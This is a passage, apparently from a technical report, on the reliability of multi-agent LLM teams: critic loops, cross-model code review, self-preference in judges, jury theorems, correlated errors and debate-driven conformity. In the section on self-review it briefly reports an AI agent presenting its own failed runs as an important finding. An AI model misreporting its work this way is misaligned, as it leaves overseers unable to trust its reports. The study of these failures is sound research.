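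The researchers expect problems such as premature consensus to persist in stronger models, which might even be more prone to agree, but this is conjecture because they tested only one model. Newer models are much less likely to get a textbook stress formula wrong, but they can still approve one another's less obvious mistakes.

### Why a lenient critic removes the benefit of a loop

Suppose a coder keeps producing drafts until a critic accepts one. Each draft is right with probability p. The critic accepts right drafts at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. In any round, the chance of a right draft that the critic accepts is pa, and the chance of a wrong one that it accepts is (1 − p)b. An accepted draft is therefore right with probability

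pa/(pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose half the drafts are right and the critic accepts 90% of the right ones. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong drafts, an accepted draft has a 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, chance of being right. If it accepts 80% of the wrong drafts, that chance falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, hardly better than the 50% chance for an unreviewed draft.

The odds that an accepted draft is right are the odds for an unreviewed draft multiplied by a/b, where a is the share of right drafts the critic accepts and b is the share of wrong drafts it accepts. With a stricter critic that accepts 45% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones, 82% of accepted drafts are still right, but the coder has to write twice as many drafts. If a and b are equal, review makes no difference to quality.

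A good critic also can't fully make up for a poor coder. If only 15% of drafts are right, the critic that accepts 20% of wrong drafts raises the figure to 44%, and the one that accepts 80% raises it to 17%.

The same calculation shows when a second critic is worth adding. Suppose both critics must approve a draft, their verdicts are independent, and half the drafts are right. If each critic accepts 20% of wrong drafts, adding the second raises an accepted draft's chance of being right from 82% to 95%. If each accepts 80%, the chance rises only from 53% to 56%. If the second critic always repeats the first one's verdict, adding it doesn't change the chance in either case.

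The formula assumes that drafts are independent and equally likely to be right, that the critic's two rates stay the same, and that the loop can continue until the critic accepts a draft. Real teams depart from all of these assumptions. The Coder usually revises its previous draft, so a fault that the Critic can't recognise may survive every round. The Critic may also become more lenient as the conversation goes on, and a turn limit may end the loop before any draft is good enough. Revision can also do better than the formula predicts, if the Critic explains a fault well enough to make the next draft more likely to be right.

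### Writers and reviewers in software

A reviewer's effect can be measured more clearly in software, because hidden tests can score the program before and after the review. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 116 medium and hard competitive programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a program for every problem, and each model then reviewed both sets of programs once. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft and returned a final program, but could not run anything.

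The study reports how many programs each review repaired and spoiled, which gives the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ:

| Writer | Reviewer | Repaired | Spoiled | c | γ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 78.8% | 6.0% | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 63.6% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 30.0% | 12.3% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
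| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 30.0% | 2.8% | 91.4% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5's reviews lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs, which would have stayed at 91.4% if it had approved them all unchanged. GPT-5.5 was too ready to change correct work, the opposite of the finite element Critics' mistake.

Claude's high starting accuracy explains only a small part of the damage. If GPT-5.5 had reviewed Claude's programs with the same rates it achieved on its own, the pass rate would have fallen by about 1 point instead of 8.6. Claude's few remaining errors were probably harder to repair. From reading individual cases, the researchers also suspect that GPT-5.5 tended to replace a working method when it was unsure. In one problem about medians, it replaced a correct program based on a sorted list with a new one that failed. They did not measure how often this happened, and they suggest having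 the reviewer first decide whether to change anything.

Claude reviewed its own programs significantly better than GPT-5.5 did. On GPT-5.5's programs, Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5's self-review was only six problems out of 116. The reviewer's ability may matter more than whether it is a different model from the writer, but the study tested only one pair of models, of unequal strength, so its results can't separate the two effects.

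Some of the repairs may have involved little programming. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading GPT-5.5's answer. Xiang and colleagues do not count such cases separately, so the correction rates for GPT-5.5's programs may overstate how well the reviewers found faulty logic.

Claude alone passed 91.4% of the problems at about $0.23 each, while the best pair, GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, passed 89.7% at $0.44.

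### When a model reviews its own work

An agent that favours its own output may approve drafts it should reject. The research group Epoch AI has tested recent models on tasks from its own work, such as data analysis and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An earlier account of the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gives an example of a model misjudging its own work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

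In an engineering team, the Coder and the Critic are often the same model, so the Critic may judge the Coder's draft as it would its own. This would raise b in the acceptance formula. Suppose a critic normally accepts 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, but 95% and 40% when its own model wrote them. If half the drafts are correct, the probability that an accepted draft is correct falls from 82% to 70%.

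Other studies give a more mixed picture of how common this preference is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine favoured other models' output, and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own output. Developers therefore can't assume that a given model will judge its own output leniently.

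Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. A model that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using answers from other models of similar ability as a baseline. The measured preference then almost disappeared on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, but seven of the eleven models still showed a significant preference on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

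A reviewer may pass a wrong answer because it favours work it recognises or because it makes the same mistake as the writer. The effect on the team is much the same, but the remedies differ. If the reviewer favours work it recognises, disguising the draft's style could help. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between judges recognising a wrong answer as their own and favouring it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar link on LiveCodeBench, where judges graded programs against a list of criteria. Disguising the style would not help if the reviewer relies on the same wrong formula as the writer.

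The author's name seems to affect a reviewer's grades less than the work itself does. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents graded 25 Python snippets with randomly assigned author labels. Claude graded code about the same whether it was labelled as Claude's or Codex's, and Codex favoured its own label only slightly. Both gave somewhat higher grades to code labelled as human-written.

Epoch's comparison with human work also doesn't show whether the models favoured their own output or model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a general preference for model-written text but no detectable extra preference for a model's own. If engineering reviewers share this general preference, replacing the Critic with a different model would not remove the bias. Self-review can still catch many errors. GPT-5.5, for example, repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs.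 But a reviewer's approval is weak evidence until someone has measured how often that reviewer accepts wrong drafts from the model it is reviewing.

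## Solving a problem several times independently and comparing the answers

A critic that reads a draft may adopt the draft's assumptions. If several agents instead solve the whole problem separately, a mistake in one solution can't influence the others. Anthony Patera and Rohan Abeyaratne of MIT use this approach in *An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems*. Their system runs a solving agent N times, and then one more agent compares the N solutions and recommends one.

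Each solver gets the same problem as text and images. It fills in missing data, chooses a mathematical model, calculates the answer and justifies it. It is instructed to do any arithmetic by writing and running a Python script. The software then joins the solutions into one file for the comparing agent, which has no answer key. This agent mostly follows the majority, although it isn't instructed to count votes. The user receives all the solutions and the comparison, then decides whether to accept the recommendation. Unless stated otherwise, the agents ran on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, at its high effort setting.

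One of the test problems shows why a single run is not enough. A heavy ball rests on a horizontal beam that is hinged at one end. A rope runs from the ball over a pulley and back down to the beam, where it is tied. The task is to find how hard the ball presses on the beam. The force is less than the ball's full weight, W, which is the tempting answer, because the rope carries part of that weight. The rope also pulls up on the beam, and this pull has to balance the turning effect of the ball about the hinge. If the rope hangs vertically and the ball sits twice as far from the hinge as the point where the rope is tied, the rope's pull is twice the force between ball and beam, so the ball presses with only W/3. o4-mini solved the problem correctly in about 85% of runs, but an engineer who runs it once can't tell whether the answer is one of the other 15%.

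### Counting answers and reading the reasoning

Patera and Abeyaratne give several examples of problems that a single run sometimes gets wrong, but no success rate for the whole Agency. One problem is to find how the heat flowing from a plate into still air depends on the plate's length. All ten solvers picked the right option out of five, but at the low effort setting nine did. The tenth used the formula for air driven by a fan, although the problem ruled out fans, and matched its result to an option with the opposite sign in the exponent. The comparing agent rejected this solution for using the wrong kind of airflow but did not mention the mismatched sign.

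Another problem concerns three structural members joined by pins. Eight of the ten solvers chose the right formula for the force on one pin. The comparing agent found the error in the other two solutions and also criticised one of the eight for incomplete reasoning, which a simple count of answers would have missed. GPT-5 performed better than o4-mini overall, but it could still make a mistake on an exercise from the first week of a mechanics course. Two of three solvers correctly calculated how far a bar stretches, and the comparing agent found a sign error in the third solution.

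In the apple problem, the solvers get a photograph of an apple beside a ruler and have to predict how the apple warms from 7°C in a kitchen at about 23°C. The two solvers simplified the flow of heat inside the apple in different but defensible ways. One also left out thermal radiation, which is harder to defend, and its prediction was considerably worse. Still air carries heat so slowly that an apple on a counter gains roughly as much heat by radiation as from the air, although textbooks often teach that radiation matters only at high temperatures. The comparing agent recommended the solution that included radiation, but Patera and Abeyaratne thought the agent should have been more critical of the other one.

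This example suggests how a majority vote could mislead, since if nine solvers omit radiation and one includes it, the vote chooses the wrong model. Patera and Abeyaratne expect the comparing agent to choose the one correct solution, because an omission is usually obvious once somebody points it out. That is plausible, but the apple test had one solution of each kind, so it did not show whether the agent would choose a correct minority over a majority. They acknowledge that if no solver includes the missing physics, the comparing agent may well recommend a wrong answer without warning. Their remedy is to add the missing knowledge to the solvers' instructions.

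Sometimes the problem has no single answer. Two solvers calculated how hard one can press down on an upright ruler before it bends sideways. Both correctly chose the direction in which the ruler bends most easily, but they made different assumptions about its ends. One treated both ends as hinged, while the other left the top free to move, which lowers the force to a quarter if the base is firmly fixed. The description of a palm on a ruler doesn't determine which assumption is right, and collecting more answers would only show which one the model makes more often. The disagreement is useful because it shows the engineer what to find out about the supports.

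### What the jury theorem promises

The argument for running several solvers goes back to a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* explains that it concerns a majority vote between two answers. If each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their votes are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

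With five solvers, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are right. The probability of this is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For the ball and beam, p is about 0.85, and the three terms are 0.138, 0.392 and 0.444. They add up to 97%. If p is 0.4, the same formula gives 32%, so the vote is worse than a single run, and adding solvers lowers it further:

| Number of solvers | Majority right if p = 0.85 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
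|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 27% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% |

These figures apply before anyone has seen the votes. Afterwards, the size of the majority gives more information. Suppose that M of the N solvers gave the more common of two answers, and that one of the two is right. Patera and Abeyaratne show that the more common answer is right with probability

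1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(2M − N))

The exponent 2M − N is the majority's lead, so the number of solvers matters only through the lead. For five solvers, the formula gives:

| Votes | Majority right if p = 0.85 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99.98% | 12% |
| 4 to 1 | 99.5% | 23% |
| 3 to 2 | 85% | 40% |

An answer that wins three votes to two is no more likely to be correct than the answer from a single run, so it helps to look at the split as well as the winner. If each run is correct less than half the time, a unanimous answer is less likely to be correct than one that wins a split vote.

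The engineer doesn't know p, however. Patera and Abeyaratne suggest estimating it from the votes, so eight matching answers out of ten would give 0.8. But if the model gave the same wrong answer 80% of the time, the votes would look the same. They recognise this and propose first checking that the model does well on similar problems with known answers. That helps, but a model with a high average score can still usually be wrong on a few problems.

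Because the theorem covers only two possible answers, it can also make voting look less promising than it is. If a model is right in 40% of runs and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will still get the most votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports a set of problems where a model was right in more than half of its runs on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%. More runs help as long as the correct answer is the most common. If a wrong answer is the most common, the chance that the vote is right falls towards zero as runs are added, even though the chance that at least one run is right rises towards 100%. An agent that compares the runs by reading their reasoning could in principle still find the right answer to such a problem.

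### Independent runs that are wrong together

Repeated runs of one model can be independent on a given problem and still make the same mistake. Suppose that on nine problems out of ten, a model is right in 95% of its runs. On the tenth, which contains a trap, it is right in only 10% of runs and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 86.5%, close to the figure for the ball and beam. With this average, Condorcet's formula gives five solvers a correct majority 98% of the time. The real figure is 90%, and more runs cannot raise it above that, because the majority answer on the trap problems is almost always wrong. All five runs agree on 76% of the problems, and about 8% of those unanimous answers are wrong. Applying the average accuracy to every problem would put that share at about 0.01%.

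The runs in this example don't influence one another, but the trap biases each of them towards the wrong answer. Dietrich and List make a similar point about human jurors in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's independence assumption requires each juror's vote to depend directly on the facts of the case, but jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, more jurors won't help. Solvers likewise share the problem statement, and runs of one model also share everything the model learned in training. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's assumptions with more defensible ones and reach a more modest conclusion, that large groups are fallible but better than small ones.

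Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect with 15 open-weight models. The models answered 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, and produced 2.5 million answers without communicating. The researchers divided each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its runs share, and the deviation of the individual run. The mean squared error of an average over N runs is then

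S + B/N

where S is the mean squared shared error and B is the variance between runs. Averaging reduces only the second term.

Two runs' deviations from the average answer to a question were almost uncorrelated, so the runs were independent, as averaging requires. But the error shared by all runs on a question made up a median of 91% of the variance in the errors, so averaging thirty runs reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the runs had been right on average for each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. The models were small and did the task badly, often missing by a factor of more than 100, so these percentages won't carry over to a current model doing beam calculations. However, any model's error can be divided into a part that averaging can remove and a shared part that it can't.

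### Whether different models make different mistakes

An obvious response is to use solvers from different companies, because a problem that misleads one model may not mislead another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In the other collection, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

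Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but in the first collection the difference was only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, because the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less variety than expected.

The comparison with random picking exaggerates how alike the models are. Test writers choose wrong options that look tempting, so even strangers would pick the same wrong option more often than chance. An open-ended engineering problem has no list of options, so wrong answers can vary more. But some mistakes are tempting even without a list, such as answering W in the ball-and-beam problem.

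*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked for questions that none of 37 models could answer. It found 160 out of more than 12,000, and on some of them every model chose the same one of nine wrong answers. A few of the 160 may be errors in the answer key, but voting among the models could not have corrected the rest.

Researchers measure shared errors in different ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Suppose two models each solve 100 problems. Both are right on 80, exactly one is right on 12 (6 for each model), and both are wrong on 8, with the same wrong answer on 6 of those. Kim and colleagues count shared wrong answers among the problems that both models get wrong, which gives 6 of 8, or 75%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts them among the problems that at least one model gets wrong, which gives 6 of 20,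 or 30%. An engineer who sees two matching answers needs to know how often a matching answer is right. Here the models gave the same answer on 86 problems and were right on 80 of them, or 93%, while each model alone is right 86% of the time. If their errors were independent, a matching answer would be right at least 97% of the time.

### Four models and six unanimous errors

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve each problem once without seeing each other's work. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.47, where 0 means that one model's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 means that they always fail on the same problems. The correlation was 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes and 0.68 for repeated runs of one model, so using different models reduced the correlation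 but left most of it.

How much this variety helps depends on the problems. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote among the four models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for a vote among 32 runs of one model. Part of that gain could come from including stronger models, but when Liu compared mixed and single-model panels of equal average accuracy, the mixed panels were still 12 to 17 points better. This advantage almost disappeared on the 2025 competition and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

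On 6 of the 198 science questions, which come from GPQA, all four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Liu examined each case. Two were grading errors, in which the software failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format. The other four came from a convention or assumption that all the models shared:

- In a chemistry problem, the models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual textbook unit. The expected answer was the same quantity per gram.
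- In an astronomy problem, they linked an absorption line to hydrogen's well-known 21-centimetre line and answered accordingly. The expected answer was the cold atomic gas between the stars.
- They calculated that a particle makes 2,500 revolutions in a type of accelerator called a synchrocyclotron. The expected number was 3,536.
- They identified the product of a chemical reaction but left out the description of how its atoms are arranged in space.

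Only the accelerator answer looks like a miscalculation. The expected number is larger by a factor of √2, which would fit if the models had assumed that the particle receives the full peak voltage at each gap crossing. The enthalpy was correct in a different unit, and the description of the reaction product was incomplete. An engineer might forgive these two errors, but a program that read the enthalpy in the wrong unit would not work correctly.

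The panel was unanimous on few of the 198 questions. Liu reports that 76.9% of its unanimous answers were right, which, with six errors, implies that there were only 26 such answers. Counting the two misgraded answers as correct raises the figure to 22 out of 26, or 85%. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the four models agreed 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those answers were right.

The GPQA figures are somewhat uncertain. The panel's most common answer was marked right on only 37% of the questions, which is low for models of this generation. The grading may have rejected more correct answers than the two Liu found, because Liu checked only the unanimous errors.

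### Judges from different companies

Agents can also vote on whether somebody else's work is good, as a panel of critics would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

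n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here the correlation between judges, ρ, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. The human annotators often disagreed among themselves, so some of these errors are differences of interpretation. The gap would probably be smaller on a question with a definite answer, such as whether two support forces add up to the load.

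*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used newer models to test whether judges from different companies make less correlated errors. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses. Among the strongest models, changing the company made essentially no difference. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three versions of Google's Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge.

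Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the good judges appear to fail together. The fewer real errors the judges make, the more a few wrong labels affect the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation, but they tested this on ten weaker judges, which made far more real errors.

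Combining strong and weak models made their errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six strong ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% but still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves. On a second set of comparisons, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found that, for estimates, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. An additional solver with independent errors helps only if it contributes more right answers than wrong ones.

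### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between separate solvers is evidence that an answer is correct, for programs as well as for numbers. Liu had models write short Python programs and counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs for the same inputs. When all the programs agreed, 95.2% passed hidden tests, compared with 52.9% when they did not. An engineering team could check finite element programs the same way, without a reference answer, by running them on several loads and comparing the results.

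Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. If a problem has one right answer and two solvers differ, at least one is wrong, however alike their models are. A team can therefore save money by running two models first and calling two more only if the first two disagree. In Liu's test on MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of the full panel with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four. However, the additional models aren't called when the first two make the same mistake, so they can't correct it.

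Some disagreement is normal when there are many solvers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. Too little disagreement can be a sign of shared errors. In the example with the trap problems, votes are unanimous on 76% of the problems, while the model's average accuracy would predict 48% if every problem were equally hard. Sasahara and colleagues point out that easy questions also make votes more uniform, so difficulty has to be taken into account before blaming shared errors.

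A team can best judge how reliable agreement is by running its solvers on problems of the same kind with known answers and counting how often an agreed answer is wrong. Like correction and corruption rates, the result depends on the kind of problem, and the 99.5% on MATH-500 did not hold on GPQA.

Having solvers use different methods may catch more errors than having them use different language models. One solver could calculate a beam's deflection from a textbook formula while another builds a finite element model, so a mistake in the finite element code would affect only one answer. But they could still agree on a wrong answer if both made the same wrong assumption about the beam's supports, or if both treated copper as elastic at a stress where it would yield, as the MechAgents team did.

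*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of votes for an answer can understate a panel's reliability when its members work separately and overstate it after they communicate. A team that wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore record each solver's answer before discussion begins.

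## How discussion can spread a wrong answer

A debate starts with separate answers, but the agents then read each other's work, so their later answers are no longer independent. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used a common version of the procedure:

1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The software copies the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's input, next to the agent's own answer. If the text is too long, a model summarises it.
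3. Each agent examines all the solutions and writes an updated answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new answers. Wynn and colleagues ran two of these rounds.
5. The most common answer becomes the group's answer.

The agents can't influence each other until step 2, so a vote taken after step 1 shows what the group would have answered without discussion. This makes it the natural comparison for a debate.

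### Giving way and being put right

Suppose three agents calculate the force on the right support of the 10-metre beam, with its load of 10 kilonewtons 3 metres from the left end. Agent A gets the correct answer, 3 kilonewtons. Agents B and C measure the distance to the load from the wrong end and get 7. A then reads their two tidy solutions, which agree with each other and give support forces that add up to the load. It concludes that it must have confused the two supports and changes its answer to 7, making the wrong answer unanimous. Without the discussion, the group would still have voted for 7, but the engineer would have seen a split vote and had a reason to check the answer.

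Now suppose only B makes the mistake. B reads in A's solution that the left support must carry more of the load because the load is closer to it. B finds its error and changes its answer from 7 to 3.

In both cases, a lone agent joined the majority, and the two conversations could look very similar. An agent that always does this adopts the majority's answer whether it is right or wrong, so discussion never changes the outcome of the group's vote. Debate can improve on a vote only if good arguments sway the agents more than popular answers do.

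### Why talk alone may not help

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical version of this point. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers, and the agent adds weight to each answer it reads. Suppose an agent has 6 units of weight on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads one answer from another agent with the same beliefs. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 7/11. Otherwise it falls to 6/11. The average is

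0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The belief changes in each case, but its average stays the same however many rounds follow. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The result assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who start from different assumptions and show that a debate can do better than a vote.

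Choi and colleagues also compared the two methods on seven benchmarks, using five agents that ran on the same model. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

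For Qwen, the vote's lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from one benchmark of simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate was right 76% of the time. On the other six benchmarks, the vote and the debate both averaged about 73%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points on those six.

The arithmetic result is also worse than the theory predicts. After three rounds of discussion, the Qwen agents' accuracy was 67%, well below a single agent's 81%, because they had changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

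### How right answers turned wrong

Wynn and colleagues studied groups of three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or a mixture of them. The questions came from CommonSenseQA, the multiple-choice set MMLU and the school arithmetic set GSM8K. Each group answered 100 questions from each set, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table shows the accuracy of the group's vote before and after the debate for six of the ten groups:

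| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

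Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of agent group and question set, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop, 12 points, came when one Llama agent debated two Mistral agents on MMLU. That group ended at 28.0%, below even the 34.0% that a single Mistral agent scored.

Wynn and colleagues emphasise that a weak agent can make a stronger majority perform worse, as in the group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent. But three Llama agents also lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points without a weaker partner, so the Mistral agent probably caused only part of the loss. Results were better on GSM8K, where six of the ten groups improved, possibly because a worked calculation is easier to check than an argument about common sense.

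In many groups, accuracy kept falling from one round to the next. Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Some agents that had kept a right answer in the first round gave it up in the second. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

Giving way can be sensible, since being outnumbered by equally able agents is some evidence of a mistake. The instructions may also have encouraged agents to give way, because they asked each one for "an updated answer" and offered the other solutions as advice. Wynn and colleagues tried telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it, but this did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

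### What went wrong in 100 failed debates

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested debate more broadly, with nine models and 13 datasets, six of which include images. They took up to 500 questions from each dataset and compared three kinds of debate. In LLM Debate, three agents discuss the question for two rounds, much as in the study by Wynn and colleagues. In DMAD, three agents each use a different method of reasoning. In Div-MAD, one agent argues for an answer and another has to argue against it. The table gives average accuracy on the seven text datasets:

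| Model | One answer | Vote among five | LLM Debate | DMAD | Div-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 42.6% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 55.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 64.9% | 60.1% |

LLM Debate beat the vote with four of the five models, but never by more than 1.3 points, and it used far more text. Div-MAD did worse than a single answer with every model, so ordering an agent to disagree is a poor way to counter conformity. More rounds of debate helped little. More agents seemed to help somewhat, although on the mathematics set, going from two agents to six raised accuracy by only 3.2 points, and the rise was not steady.

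These results are more favorable to debate than those of Wynn and colleagues, even with the same model on the same benchmark. On MMLU, Llama scored 74.6% with debate and 73.4% with the vote. But a single Llama agent scored 71.8% in this study and 55.6% in theirs. The prompts, settings and scoring evidently affect the scores a good deal, so neither study gives a general figure for the effect of debate.

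Li and colleagues then read 100 failed debates and sorted them by cause. In 65, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions, which the paper calls collective delusion. In 17, a right answer came up but was not chosen as the final answer. In the other 18, either an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus, or the discussion degenerated through repetition or badly formatted answers.

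So the beam example, where A gives up a right answer, represents at most 18 of the 100 failures. It is harder to tell how much harm discussion did in the 65. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating independently, from blind spots shared by similar models, which can make all the agents wrong before they talk. Separating the two causes requires each agent's answer from before the discussion. The review of these 100 cases also covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often debate corrected a wrong answer.

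### Controlling who reads whom

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) proposed limiting conformity by controlling which agents read each other's answers. After each round of debate, their system, DEAR, measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small neural network uses these measurements to select which agents will see which others' answers in the next round. A second network adjusts the randomness of each agent's next answer. The researchers trained both networks by rewarding them when the debate ended in the right answer, and left the language models unchanged.

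The paper follows three agents through a physics question that asks how many loops a diagram contains, given a formula with the factor 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent said three, and the other two mistook the exponent for the number of loops and said six. In an ordinary debate, the agent with the right answer would have read both wrong solutions. DEAR withheld them for one round, and the agent rechecked its work and stayed with three. One of the agents that had said six read the other two solutions, worked out the factor for each loop and changed its answer to three. The last agent did the same a round later, after reading the same argument from both of the others.

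Wu and colleagues measured how often a right agent facing a wrong majority switched to the majority's answer, and how often a wrong agent facing a right majority did so. They used three agents running on Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Right agent misled, ordinary debate | Right agent misled, DEAR | Wrong agent corrected, ordinary debate | Wrong agent corrected, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
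| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
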